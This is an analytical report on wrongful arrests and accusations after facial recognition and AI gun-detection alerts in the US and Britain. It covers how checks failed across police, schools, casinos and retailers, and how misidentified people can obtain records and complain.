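In their June complaint, the ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v. City of Jacksonville Beach* (2026), Dillon's lawyers named FACES as the database the sergeant searched. The Pinellas County sheriff runs FACES, which held over 38.5 million images in 2022, including driver's licence photographs. In the July version, the lawyers refer only to a facial recognition database and no longer sue the sheriff.

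The investigating officer telephoned Dillon the same day. Dillon recalls denying any involvement and describing a scar from his hairline to his nose. He says the officer replied that he was convinced it was Dillon. In January 2024, another officer showed six photographs to the restaurant's manager, who wrote that she was "100% percent sure" about Dillon's photograph. She had been working that night but had been too busy to hear everything the man said to the girl. Police never showed the photographs to the girl.

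The case file has no entries between 19 January and 31 July, when the investigator applied for a warrant. A judge signed it the next day. The table lists the main differences Dillon alleges between what the investigator knew and what he told the judge.

| What the investigator knew | What the warrant application contained |
|---|---|
| The manager called the man a regular customer, and Dillon lived more than 300 miles away | Neither fact |
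| Plate readers had not recorded either of Dillon's vehicles in the county from 1 to 3 November | Nothing about the search |
| Dillon had denied involvement and described his scar | Nothing about the call |
| The image was of poor quality | The "93% match", with no warning about the image |
| The manager had not heard everything the man said | A statement that her description was similar to the girl's |
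| The manager saw the photographs one at a time and then all together | A description of the line-up as "sequential" |

The most serious of these omissions is the manager's evidence. She identified Dillon partly because she claimed to know the man as a regular, but a regular at that restaurant was very unlikely to live 300 miles away. If her memory of his visits was right, her identification was probably wrong, and the judge heard only about the identification. The other omissions matter less. Plate readers do not cover every road, and Dillon could have travelled in someone else's car. Guilty people also deny accusations, and his lawyers allege that the investigator never recorded the call, which may make its contents harder to prove.

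Deputies arrested Dillon at home on 26 August 2024. When his wife protested that he had never been to the area, a deputy replied that it was not their investigation. He spent the night in jail and pledged his truck to pay for bail. Prosecutors dropped the charges on 24 October. His lawyers believe that the culprit ordered through an app and that police could have traced the account, but that nobody asked McDonald's for the records.

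### Alvi Choudhury

In the British case, police relied on their own comparison of two faces and did not hold a line-up. In January 2026, Hampshire officers arrested Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer, at his home in Southampton over a burglary in Milton Keynes, more than 100 miles away. He had never been there and had been working at the time. He waited ten hours in a cell for officers from Thames Valley Police, the force investigating the burglary. By his account, they laughed when he asked whether the man in the picture looked like him. They released him at about 2 a.m. He learned only after he complained that facial recognition was involved.

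Choudhury says that in 2021 someone attacked him on a night out, and police wrongly treated him as a suspect. They released him without charge but kept his photograph on file.

Thames Valley Police wrote to him that the arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology", but concluded that it had not racially profiled him, because officers had compared the images themselves before the arrest. That may be right if profiling means suspecting him because of his race. But even an unbiased comparison by officers could not remove the bias in the national database's software, which at one of the lower settings in the National Physical Laboratory's test returned far more wrong faces for Asian people than for white people.

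Wilding reported the case for Liberty Investigates. Its parent organisation, the civil liberties group Liberty (2026), used the case to call for an immediate halt to the rollout of facial recognition. Wilding also found two solicitors working on other claims of wrongful arrest after a match.

### How often police skip corroboration

Washington Post reporters tried to find out how often American police arrest someone on a facial recognition match without independent evidence linking that person to the crime. Using contracts, media reports and public records requests, they identified 75 departments that use facial recognition. Forty shared records of cases in which it had led to arrests, but 17 of those departments gave too little detail to show whether officers had sought independent evidence. Fifteen of the other 23 departments, in 12 states, had arrested people without any. Most of these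 arrests went against the department's own policy.

The figure of 15 counts departments, not arrests, so a department that made one such arrest counts the same as one that makes them every week. The 23 are not a random sample, because they kept detailed records and agreed to share them. Among all 40 departments that supplied records, the share that made such an arrest could be anywhere from 38%, if none of the 17 with unclear records had, to 80%, if all of them had. The reporters could not assess the 35 departments that shared nothing, and written records may leave out evidence that officers gathered.

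An arrest without corroboration is not necessarily wrongful. Of four such arrests in Florence, Kentucky, one led to a guilty plea and the other three cases were pending when the Post published. The result also depends on what counts as independent evidence. *Arrested by AI*, the project's summary in the Online Journalism Awards, reports that police often confirmed matches only by comparing the faces themselves or by holding a photo line-up. The reporters did not accept these as independent evidence, and the line-up calculation above supports their view. Florence's prosecutor disagreed and told the Post that officers must be able to use common sense.

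### Counting wrongful arrests

Dillon's lawyers count 15 known wrongful arrests in the United States after false matches. The Post had counted eight in January 2025, and Yu and Wessler 14 in April 2026. The count has grown partly because some cases became public years after the arrest. Police arrested Gatlin and Kimberlee Williams in the summer of 2021, but the public learned of his case in January 2025 and of hers in April 2026. More arrests from recent years will probably also come to light late.

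The lists also include different cases. The Post counted Jason Vernau, whom Miami police jailed for three days over a fraudulent cheque. The software had correctly identified him in a bank's video, but the bank had sent police footage of the wrong customer. The ACLU's list omits him but includes Jason Killinger, whom Reno police arrested after a casino's system matched him. A case similar to Vernau's emerged in October 2026, according to Biometric Update's *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*. A sex offender had used a supermarket manager's Facebook photographs on a dating app, and the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office searched for the face and arrested the manager. Adding Vernau and the manager to the lawyers' 15 gives 17.

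News4JAX's *Fort Myers man sues Jax Beach police, JSO after AI facial recognition* (2026) gives a much higher figure, more than two dozen since 2019, which it attributes to Dillon's lawyers. The lawyers' complaint, filed two days earlier, gives 15, so the station may have misheard "more than a dozen".

Nobody knows how many wrong matches have led to arrests. Most American police departments do not have to report that they use facial recognition, and few keep records of it. The Post found only seven states that explicitly require police or prosecutors to disclose its use. People whose charges are dropped, or who plead guilty to avoid a trial, may never learn that a facial recognition search produced their name. The number of arrests that follow a search is also unknown, so even a complete list of mistakes would not show how often they happen. New York's main facial recognition unit alone carried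 out about 26,000 analyses in 2025. Police can fairly argue that the known errors are few compared with the number of searches, but most searches do not end in an arrest, so this comparison does not show how often the people arrested were wrongly matched.

### A lead and what police do with it

Police agencies generally describe a match as a lead and blame wrongful arrests on investigators who fail to follow it up. After Dillon sued, the Pinellas County Sheriff's Office stated that results are never "matches" and that it was wrong to find probable cause solely because someone's photograph had appeared in them. The Jacksonville sheriff has said that if anyone offered him a facial recognition hit as probable cause, he would probably throw them out of his office. Jacksonville Beach police replied that prosecutors decide whether to seek a warrant. Even Dillon's lawyer Nathan Wessler called the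 search result "a lead" in WUSF's *How an AI facial recognition tool led to a Florida man's wrongful arrest* (2026).

A good deal of evidence supports this view. Police could have cleared most of the people on the Post's list by checking an alibi or comparing tattoos. After the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol, federal investigators combined facial recognition with phone location data and social media posts, and the cases led to more than 1,200 convictions. Mistaken witnesses were also a problem before this software existed, and they contributed to the convictions in 986 cases that have ended in exoneration since 1989. Biometric Update's *Problem with police use of facial recognition isn't with the biometrics* argues that the software is, if anything, too good at finding people who look like the suspect.

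A search that finds very close lookalikes makes an officer's eye and a witness's memory less reliable as checks, so the tool cannot be separated entirely from its use. An investigator could follow up a software match exactly as good practice requires after an ordinary tip, including with a fair line-up, and still learn little. The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office defended another arrest, of Jalil Richardson, partly by saying that the victim had picked him from a line-up, according to Common Dreams' *Florida Man's Wrongful Arrest Suit Highlights Dangers of AI Facial Recognition*. Prosecutors dropped that case after Richardson produced time sheets showing that he had been at work in North Carolina.

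The software also affects who comes under suspicion. Without the search, an officer in Jacksonville Beach would have had no reason to consider a man in Fort Myers. Settings and displays matter too, because a system can reject a picture that is too poor to compare, as live systems do, or return names anyway. Law professor Jeffrey Vagle argues in *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability* that relying on such tools can become a way for police to avoid accountability, whether or not they intend it. He cites Angela Lipps, whom police jailed for more than five months after a false match, and the vendor's response that its product requires independent corroboration.

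Like the "sole basis" statutes, a policy that treats matches only as leads leaves open what further evidence an officer needs. Jacksonville Beach's policy told officers to rely on "the agency's own identity determination" and not solely on the software, and Dillon's lawyers argue that an officer could reasonably think a line-up was enough. Under the 2024 settlement of Robert Williams's lawsuit, Detroit's police may no longer seek an arrest warrant based only on a match and a photo line-up. Indiana has adopted a similar rule by statute.

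## What goes wrong when several organisations share the checking?

In Robert Dillon's case, one police agency ran the face search and another sought the warrant. The second agency received the "93% match" without any warning that the image was poor. Warnings can be lost in this way wherever one organisation runs the software and another acts on its output. Schools with gun detection software rely on the police to respond, casinos call officers to deal with people their cameras have flagged, and some police departments use a neighbouring department's facial recognition. In three American cases, someone involved judged the alert correctly, but the judgement came too late or had no effect on the people acting on the alert.

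### Kenwood High School

On the evening of 20 October 2025, four teenagers were waiting outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, for a lift home from football practice. One of them, Taki Allen, had a bag of crisps. The school ran its camera images through Omnilert Gun Detect, software that looks for objects resembling firearms, and the software flagged the object in his hand. The students' lawyers say the software put the probability of a gun at 90%.

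Two groups should check such an alert before officers respond. According to Matthews (2026) in *What is Omnilalert?*, the vendor's monitoring staff look first and forward any alert they cannot dismiss. Safety staff at the school system's central office then validate or cancel the alert, and they notify the police only if they validate it. Principals and other administrators receive the same messages, but only for awareness, according to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025).

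| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert's alert goes out for review |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two school safety officials and a police department representative review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

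At least six police cars came, according to the students' lawyers. Officers, many with guns drawn, ordered the four students to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them, but found no weapon. The software had reported only a possible gun and the alert had been cancelled, but by then the officers were responding to a report of a person with a weapon.

Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education reported on the incident in November 2025. It found that fifteen people had received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the county police, according to The Banner, a Baltimore news site. The principal opened the message on a phone, followed a link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image. Investigators found that someone who did this could miss the text message cancelling the alert. The principal reported learning of the cancellation only after talking to police,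 who had already cleared the school grounds.

Training, like the alert itself, was poorly documented. School officials told investigators that administrators had received in-person training before the system went live, but the investigators could not verify this because the officials produced no attendance logs. The school system had held only a few meetings on the alerts and given no individual training. According to WMAR-2 News, a local television station, the inspector general also warned that the school system loses control of an alert once the police are involved.

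The inspector general found that Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged, and that fewer than 1% of the alerts that reached the county's school system between November 2023 and November 2025 required a call to the police. So of every 10,000 flagged objects, about 400 reached the schools and fewer than four needed a police response. News reports often turn this finding into a false alert rate of over 99%. The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips*, for example, attributes that figure to the inspector general. But some of the alerts that needed no police response were for replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look, and an alert about a replica gun is hard to call a plain mistake. The share of alerts that were simply wrong is probably still very high, but these figures do not measure it.

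One of the students' lawyers says there are 12 false alerts a day across the county. Each of the county's 165 schools would then see a false alert about once a fortnight and an alert that needed the police less than once every three years, so a principal would have much more practice with harmless alerts than with real ones. Kenwood's principal still erred on the side of calling for help, which is understandable in an American school.

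The inspector general found no evidence of racial bias, partly because the software detects objects and does not use race. That reasoning is incomplete, because face-matching software can make more errors for some groups than for others without using race. It also leaves open a question from Allen's grandfather, who asked whether the principal would have called the police if the four teenagers, who are all Black, had been white.

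### Who says what failed at Kenwood

Omnilert has consistently attributed the failure to what happened after its own part was over. In 2025 it told reporters that the image closely resembled a gun, that its staff had forwarded it within seconds and that its "involvement concluded" once the school system marked the event as resolved (CBS News Baltimore, *Baltimore County students sue over AI system*). After the students sued, the company apologised for what they had gone through. It told WMAR-2 News that everyone who received the alert was notified of the cancellation and that "a canceled alert must stay canceled" (*Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*). Even if both statements are accurate, Omnilert's staff had approved an image that the school system's staff rejected within two minutes, and the cancellation went out in a form that a person using a phone could miss. The school system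 shares responsibility for the second problem, because the inspector general recommended that its staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages.

The school system blamed a departure from procedure, under which administrators with concerns should contact the central safety office directly. It promised to remind them of this in annual training. A spokesperson had initially said that the principal followed protocol by alerting the resource officer, but then issued a clarification, The Banner reported that week. The school system accepted the inspector general's recommendations and said it had retrained all administrators and its police partners in November 2025. TMZ's *Baltimore School District Stands by A.I. Gun Detection System After Doritos Mix-Up* (2026) reports that the school system still supports the technology.

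On 17 November 2026 the four students sued Omnilert, the county, its board of education and individual school and police officials in Baltimore County Circuit Court. Their lawyers accuse school officials of using the software with "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts" (complaint, quoted in Griffith, 2026, *Students sue Baltimore County schools*). The students allege that every layer of checking failed. They say Omnilert's reviewers missed the error, the principal sent the resource officer a screenshot of the original alert without checking whether it was still active, and the officers who came had the picture but did not look at it before drawing their guns. The students want damages and an order barring the school system from using the software until it has proper procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff. The school system and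 the police declined to comment on the suit, and no court has ruled on the allegations.

Accounts differ on whether the principal knew of the cancellation. A lawyer for the students told WMAR-2 News that the principal "overrides the cancellation", which suggests a deliberate act, but the principal told investigators that the notice had gone unseen. The answer will matter a great deal to the principal's own liability but less to the design of the system, because in either case one person with no role in deciding on alerts could revive one that three responsible officials had rejected, without anyone else's agreement.

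The Kenwood incident is one among the thousands of alerts that staff have received since 2023, so it does not show how often a cancelled alert reaches the police. It is also not evidence about guns the software misses, which are the subject of a separate lawsuit against Omnilert over a fatal school shooting in Nashville.

### The casino's match in Reno

In September 2023, the facial recognition system at the Peppermill casino in Reno, Nevada, matched Jason Killinger, a truck driver, to a man the casino had banned for falling asleep on its property. The system reported a "100% match", according to court filings described in IBTimes UK's *Innocent Man Sues City After AI Misidentification Leads to Arrest*. Security guards stopped Killinger and called the police. He was carrying several identity documents, including a driving licence with his photograph, and they showed a different name from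 the banned man's.

The officer telephoned his sergeant about the contradiction. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police* recounts that the sergeant told him to arrest Killinger so that a fingerprint search could confirm who he was. The officer explained away the licence, the strongest evidence against the match, by suspecting that Killinger might have conspired with someone at the state's Department of Motor Vehicles to obtain it. Killinger spent about 11 hours in custody, four of them in handcuffs.

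The arrest was thus the way to check the identification that was supposed to justify it. Fingerprints could clear Killinger only once he was in custody. The sergeant's decision must still have looked cautious, since fingerprints are far more reliable than a casino's camera.

In a deposition on 22 January 2026, the officer took full responsibility for the arrest. He testified that it should never have happened, because a facial recognition match needs corroboration and there was none. He also said that his department customarily accepted matches from reputable businesses as identification, and that he had made as many as hundreds of such arrests. The department had no policy on facial recognition. City attorneys' filings suggest that officers thought the Peppermill casino's system "so reliable" that they would ask the casino to help identify suspects.

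Evidence from inside the casino makes that confidence look misplaced. Its security director testified that the false-positive rate was about 10%, according to Biometric Update's *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training*. A former guard swore that up to half of the alerts on his shifts were false, including as many as a dozen a day with similarity scores of 100%. He also swore that guards were constantly pressured to make arrests. If the director also meant the share of alerts that were false, even his lower figure is about twenty times the Metropolitan Police's. Guards joked about the errors, but the officer who answered their calls seems to have known only that the business was reputable.

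An attorney in the city prosecutor's office could not confirm that Killinger was the banned man and referred the case to a detective. She watched body camera footage of the man who had received the original trespass notice and saw that he was not Killinger. She concluded that the arrest was wrongful but was ordered not to write a report saying so. The order kept her finding out of the written record, where other officers might have learned from it.

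Killinger settled with the casino. Burt (2026) reports in *Civil liberties groups join lawsuit over Reno PD reliance on third-party LFR* that a federal judge allowed Killinger to add the city as a defendant in March 2026, on the ground that it had failed to train its officers, and that the ACLU and the Innocence Project have since joined the case in his support. Killinger's lawyers have asked the judge to find the city liable without a jury trial.

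His lawyers also allege that Reno police have made thousands of unlawful arrests on the strength of such matches. Even if they are right, many of those arrested may well have been correctly identified as people the casino had banned. The system's vendor and threshold are not public, so it is impossible to tell whether the software was poor or the casino had set it badly. The problem was how much the officer and his sergeant trusted the company that sent the alert. The case is a weak example of a message getting lost, because the officer was holding the contrary evidence.

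### The search in West Fargo

Police arrested Angela Lipps, from Tennessee, for crimes committed while she was about 1,200 miles away. In April and May 2025, a woman used stolen identities and fake identity cards to take money from banks in Fargo, North Dakota, and neighbouring West Fargo. Fargo's police had no facial recognition software of their own, but West Fargo's police had a licence for Clearview AI. A West Fargo investigator used it to search for the photograph on one of the fake cards, and the software returned Lipps's picture from social media.

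West Fargo police considered the same lead but declined to seek charges because nothing corroborated it, according to Lipps's lawsuit, as reported in Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother*. A Fargo detective, however, obtained a nationwide warrant. At a March 2026 press conference, Fargo's then police chief said his detectives had "assumed wrongly" that West Fargo had also submitted the banks' surveillance pictures, according to FOX 9's *Tennessee grandmother sues Fargo after being held in jail for 6 months*. The detectives believed the software had linked Lipps to the woman in the bank, but it had only linked her to a photograph on a card.

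This distinction matters because a thief can put anyone's picture on a fake card. If the photograph was of Lipps, the software was right and the detectives drew the wrong conclusion. If it was of someone who looked like her, the software made a false match as well. The public accounts do not settle this, so the case is poor evidence about the accuracy of Clearview's product. Her lawyers say she did not resemble the woman in the surveillance footage, who lacked Lipps's neck tattoo. If so, a careful look at that footage would have cleared her in either case.

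Reports differ on how long the Tennessee woman spent in jail. *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest* (Ratanpal, 2026) gives six months, while Gulf News' *Woman jailed for nearly 6 months after facial-recognition lead seeks $10 million* gives nearly six. Officers arrested her on 14 July 2025 and prosecutors dismissed the charges on 24 December, which makes 163 days, or a little over five months, so "six months" is rounded up. By her own count, she spent 108 of those days in a Tennessee jail, which leaves 55 in North Dakota.

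The Fargo warrant led to her arrest, but court records indicate that part of her detention in Tennessee involved resolving probation violations from earlier, unrelated conduct. It is therefore unclear how long the warrant alone would have kept her there. Her 55 days in North Dakota were due entirely to the bank case, which her lawyer ended by producing bank records showing that she was in Tennessee at the time of the thefts.

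Lipps sued the city and the detective for $10 million in September 2026. Her lawyers allege that the detective presented the match to the court as a positive identification, left out that it was only a lead and did not investigate further. The city denies this. Biometric Update's *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match* summarises the city's answer, which argues that investigators used facial recognition alongside other methods, that other agencies ran the searches, and that any fault belongs to Lipps or to parties the city does not control. The city also acknowledges that Fargo police had no written policy on facial recognition and gave no in-house training in it. Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026) reports that the city has asked the court to dismiss the case with prejudice, which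 would prevent Lipps from bringing the same claims again.

Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* reports that West Fargo and the state both had policies forbidding officers to rely only on a facial recognition result. Clearview, like other vendors, warns users that a match is only a lead. But these rules applied to the people who ran the search, and the lead went to Fargo's police, who had no equivalent rule. Fargo's police have since added oversight of facial recognition leads. They have also stopped using information from West Fargo's system, which is harder to understand because, by Lipps's account, West Fargo had handled the lead correctly.

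### Why the right answer did not stop anyone

In all three cases, people had some reason to think the real check would happen somewhere else. Omnilert's reviewers forward anything that could be a firearm because the company regards missing a real gun as the worst outcome, and they know the school system's staff will look next. The Reno sergeant relied on the fingerprint search. Fargo's detectives believed West Fargo had already compared the surveillance pictures. These assumptions made it easier to pass an alert on, and the alert looked better supported after every handover.

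No organisation was responsible for the whole chain. Omnilert could say that its involvement had ended, the school system had no control over the police response, and Fargo can point out that it never ran a search. The AI Act's two-person rule could have the same problem if the two people work for different organisations, because each organisation might rely on the other to check thoroughly. Separate logs could at least show who had done what.

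Separate organisations can still be good at catching mistakes because they have different habits. The school system's staff overruled the vendor's, and West Fargo reportedly rejected a lead that Fargo pursued. But a second check helps only if a rejection stops the process. At the volunteers' 21% error rate on the closest lookalikes, requiring two independent reviewers to agree would let through 4.4% of those false matches. If either reviewer can act alone, the figure rises to 38% (1 − 0.79²), which is worse than having one reviewer. In Lipps's case, one department's approval was enough to proceed, whatever the other had decided.

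A cancellation is also harder to communicate than an alert, because everyone with the power to act must read it in time, whereas only one of them needs to read an alert. If each of Kenwood's fifteen recipients had a 2% chance of missing the cancellation, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would miss it was 26%, compared with about 10% for five recipients. A missed cancellation does no harm unless the person who missed it acts on the alert, but these figures still support the inspector general's recommendation that the school system review how many people receive alerts.

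Cancellation notices also miss anyone to whom a recipient has forwarded the alert. Omnilert's notice went to the original recipients, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police*, but the principal had sent a screenshot to the resource officer, who sent it to the precinct. A screenshot does not update when the alert is cancelled. Ten people in the police department had received the original alert, and nobody has publicly explained why none of them told the officers on their way to the school that it was no longer active.

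There is a good argument for letting any one person call the police about a gun, because waiting for everyone to agree could get people killed. That argument is much weaker for a man who once fell asleep in a casino, or for a bank fraud that was already weeks old when police sought the warrant.

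## How can a misidentified person find out and object?

A driver wrongly caught by Queensland's phone-detection cameras can object fairly easily. The fine notice gives the alleged offence, time and place, and the driver can look at the photograph. The driver then has 28 days to pay, name whoever was driving, ask the Revenue Office to reconsider, or take the case to court. An objection has a real chance because the driver knows the decision, the reason for it and the deadline, can see the evidence, and can take the dispute to an independent decision-maker.

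Some innocent drivers presumably pay anyway because going to court takes time. Even so, people misidentified by facial recognition rarely get a notice they can contest. A road authority can post one because a number plate leads to an owner's address. When a camera flags a face, officers or shop staff may act within seconds against someone whose name they do not know, and usually nobody writes to that person afterwards.

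### On the street

On 23 February 2024, police near London Bridge stopped Shaun Thompson, a volunteer with the youth anti-violence group Street Fathers, after their camera software matched him with his brother. According to Holgate and Farbey, a court had issued a warrant for the brother's arrest for breach of bail, after an allegation that he had caused Thompson himself grievous bodily harm.

Ball (2026), in *Britain's Facial Recognition Boom Runs on Police Policy, Not Statute*, reports that officers told Thompson he was a "wanted man". When he asked what for, they said that was what they were there to find out. It was hard for him to show that they had misidentified him without knowing whom they were looking for.

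The stop lasted about half an hour. The officers doubted the match but made him prove his identity, and when he refused to give his fingerprints, they threatened to arrest him. Away from a police station, English law lets officers take fingerprints without consent only if they reasonably suspect the person of an offence and either cannot establish the person's name or doubt the one given.

Accounts differ on how he cleared himself. The judges record that the officers let him go after considering police records on his brother, and that a picture of his passport on his phone confirmed his identity. In Big Brother Watch's *Responding to today’s judgment*, Thompson said that his bank cards and passport "weren't enough to convince the police". Both accounts could be true if the officers accepted the passport only after checking the records on his brother.

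Knowing the name or seeing the photograph on the watchlist would have helped Thompson most. Police have a reason not to share these with everyone they stop, since doing so would reveal whom they are looking for. But officers can check the entry themselves. If they had compared Thompson's details with his brother's record at the start, the stop would probably have been much shorter.

Under the Metropolitan Police's current policy, officers should not arrest, search or detain someone on the basis of an alert alone. Computer Weekly's *How police live facial recognition subtly reconfigures suspicion* cites the academics Karen Yeung and Wenlong Li, who argue that a match alone is not reasonable suspicion, so a person stopped because of one need not answer questions. People who know this can ask whether an alert prompted the stop, who it identified them as and whether they are free to leave. Refusing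 to cooperate is riskier, as Thompson discovered, because the person stopped cannot tell what else the officers know or believe.

The policy also requires signs, a marked police vehicle or hoardings, and officers who can answer the public's questions. The force should announce deployments beforehand unless they are urgent or depend on sensitive intelligence. People can learn from these measures that cameras are scanning faces, but not that the software has matched one of them. Between 1 January and 10 October 2025, the Met's system raised 12 false alerts, and in four cases officers did not approach the person. Those four people presumably never learned of the match, so only the force's own records could show whether the software repeatedly misidentified people like them.

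Even a person arrested after a retrospective search may not learn that facial recognition was involved. Robert Williams found out in Detroit because a detective remarked that the computer must have got it wrong. Alvi Choudhury found out only by complaining to the police.

### In a shop

Several British shoppers have had to clear their names after alerts from Facewatch, a company that supplies live facial recognition to retailers and keeps a shared watchlist of suspected offenders. According to Big Brother Watch's *Woman falsely accused of theft in a Home Bargains store* (2025), more than 35 people had contacted the group after facial recognition wrongly flagged them. That number does not measure how common such errors are, because most people who have a bad experience in a shop do not contact a campaign group.

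On 29 April 2025, a member of staff at a B&M discount store in Cardiff told Byron Long, aged 66, in front of other customers that he was barred for stealing goods worth £75 on a visit 20 days earlier. *Shopper falsely accused following misuse of facial recognition technology* (Shipton, 2025) reports that he eventually obtained camera footage showing him paying for £7 worth of cat treats. The software had recognised Long correctly, but the accusation attached to his picture was false.

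In January 2026, three members of staff told Warren Rajah to leave a Sainsbury's supermarket at Elephant and Castle in London and directed him to Facewatch. Facewatch asked for his picture and a photograph of his passport, according to Asian Trader. It then told him that it had no incidents or alerts about him. Retail Gazette's *Facial recognition* reports that he had to go back to Sainsbury's, which apologised and offered him a £75 voucher. Sainsbury's said that a manager had approached the wrong person. Rajah had sent an identity document to a company that held nothing about him because the shop had not checked who its alert was about.

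In August 2026, managers at Sainsbury's in East Dulwich refused to serve Matt Arnold, a comedy promoter, because of an incident earlier that week. Facewatch said its software was not at fault, and Sainsbury's blamed human error, according to IBTimes UK's *Sainsbury's AI Facial Recognition Flags Innocent Shopper as Shoplifter*. But as Arnold left, he saw his own face ringed in red on a monitor. The red ring is hard to reconcile with the companies' account, unless the monitor also rings faces the software has not matched. Sainsbury's apologised the next day, sent him £150 in vouchers and switched the system off in that store.

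IBTimes UK's *Sainsbury's Facial Recognition Failure* reports that alerts can stay visible on staff devices for up to an hour. By then the person who triggered the alert may have gone, and someone who looks similar may be standing at the till.

A shopper needs to know which kind of mistake has happened, because it affects who holds the records.

| What went wrong | Who holds useful records | What to ask for |
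|---|---|---|
| Someone put a false accusation on the watchlist | The shop and Facewatch | The incident report and the shop's footage of the alleged theft, then deletion of the entry |
| The software confused the shopper with a person on the watchlist | Facewatch, and the shop that acted on the alert | The alert and the reason for accepting it |
| Staff approached the wrong person | Mainly the shop | Footage of the encounter and the name of the manager responsible |

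### How the companies say they check

Facewatch's privacy notice, *Our Commitment to Personal Privacy*, describes checks before and after an alert. A shop that reports a suspect must include a witness statement, and Facewatch reviews each report for evidence of an offence and reasonable grounds to suspect that person. When the software later finds a match, a second algorithm checks it, and Facewatch sends the alert only if the similarity is at least 99% or one of its analysts accepts the match. Shop staff can then compare the pictures with the customer and click "no match". In another passage, Facewatch makes the stronger promise that a trained employee checks every alert.

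When Long asked Facewatch whether it checked accusations, it replied that the users who submit them "must confirm the accuracy of the information provided" and that it had suspended the user responsible for his entry. Big Brother Watch argues that this contradicts Facewatch's promise to review every incident. But even a careful reviewer would struggle to detect a false accusation from a written statement. The reviewer would need the footage or the till record, and in Long's case the footage cleared him.

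Facewatch advertises 99.98% accuracy. IBTimes UK points out that the figure covers the two algorithms and a human verification stage, but not what shop staff do with an alert. The company issued 297,433 alerts in the first half of 2026, so if the accuracy figure is the share of alerts that were correct, about 60 were wrong. By the companies' account, the errors that affected Long, Rajah and Arnold would not count against that figure, because the match was right in Long's case and shop staff made the mistake in the other two.

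### Getting the records and leaving the watchlist

Both the shop and Facewatch have to answer a complaint. Data protection law places most duties on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. Facewatch tells its customers that they are controllers when they enter and use data, while it is the controller for the services in its system. Its chief executive said in 2022 that Facewatch, not the shops, stores and shares the data, according to Biometric Update. At the time, it shared suspects' pictures with subscribing shops within 8 miles in London and up to 46 miles in rural areas.

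A false entry can get someone ejected from a shop that had nothing to do with the accusation. Staff there would see the pictures and the type of offence, but they could not tell the customer what the evidence was, because Facewatch lets shops view only the incidents they reported themselves.

Big Brother Watch's *Facial recognition support* advises people to email both companies a subject access request, a legal demand for a copy of the personal data an organisation holds about them. They should attach identification and a photograph of their face, since the companies have to be sure whose data they are releasing. The companies must normally reply within a month. People can then point out the error and demand a correction.

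Facewatch keeps some of the evidence for less than the month allowed for a reply. It retains detected faces and alerts for up to seven days, and one passage in its notice gives only 48 hours for records of alerts about listed people. A shopper who writes after two weeks may get a truthful reply that nothing is left. The first email should therefore ask both companies to preserve the footage and the alert. Under the GDPR, a person who needs data for a legal claim can require a company to keep it even if the company no longer needs it.

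If nobody objects, Facewatch keeps an entry for up to 12 months after the last recorded incident, or two years if it involved weapons, bodily harm or a threat of either. Facewatch removes an incident that is found not to be a crime or that ends in an acquittal. This rule would not have helped Long, because police and courts have no reason to examine an accusation when a shop only bars the customer.

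B&M apologised to Long, confirmed his removal from the watchlist and offered him a £25 voucher, which he rejected. According to his complaint, the response to his access request did not include the incident report, and nobody had told him who had accused him or why he was on the list.

Requests about a police camera go to the police force, whichever company supplied the software. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS Privacy Notice* (2019) identifies the Commissioner as the data controller. Police normally decide on a request within a month, but can withhold information, for example to protect an investigation. If they do, they should tell the person and explain why. The person can then ask the ICO to check whether the restriction is lawful, or apply to a court. Here too a late request may find nothing, because the Met keeps most footage for no more than 31 days.

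Anyone whose photograph police kept after releasing them without charge, as they did with Choudhury, should also ask the force to delete it. The High Court ruled in 2012 that it was unlawful to keep such pictures on the same terms as those of convicted people, but Computer Weekly reports that police still unlawfully hold millions of them. Until a force deletes the photograph, any search of the database could return it again.

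### Complaining to a regulator

If the company or force does not put things right, a misidentified person in Britain can complain to the ICO, which can investigate and order an organisation to change what it does. In February 2022, the ICO told Facewatch that its processing failed to balance the interests of shops against the rights of individuals, and listed breaches of several articles of data protection law, including those on lawfulness, biometric data and criminal allegations. Big Brother Watch (2023) says it made its own complaint that July about the use of Facewatch in Southern Co-op shops.

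In its closing letter, the ICO (2023) accepted that preventing crime was a legitimate purpose. It decided that no regulatory action was required, given what Facewatch had done or promised to do in response to its findings, but warned that it would revisit the matter if further incidents came to light. IBTimes UK therefore overstates the outcome when it describes it as regulatory cover for shared watchlists. Most of Facewatch's responses are blacked out in the published letter, so shoppers cannot check whether it kept its promises.

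Long's complaint gave the ICO further incidents to consider. *Information Commissioner probes facial recognition case where shopper was wrongly accused* (Shipton, 2026) reports that in February 2026, more than nine months after the store turned him away, the ICO confirmed to Long that it was seeking information from both B&M and Facewatch. A woman known as Anna has also complained about both the shop, Home Bargains, and the vendor, Facewatch, with help from a data rights law firm, according to Big Brother Watch's *My mum is “scared to go shopping alone*. Naming both companies makes it harder for each to refer the regulator to the other.

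The ICO has no fixed deadline for deciding a complaint. If a complainant hears nothing about progress within three months, a tribunal can order the ICO to move the complaint forward, but the tribunal cannot decide whether the complaint is justified. This is slow for someone barred from the local supermarket, compared with the 28 days in which a Queensland driver can send a disputed fine to court.

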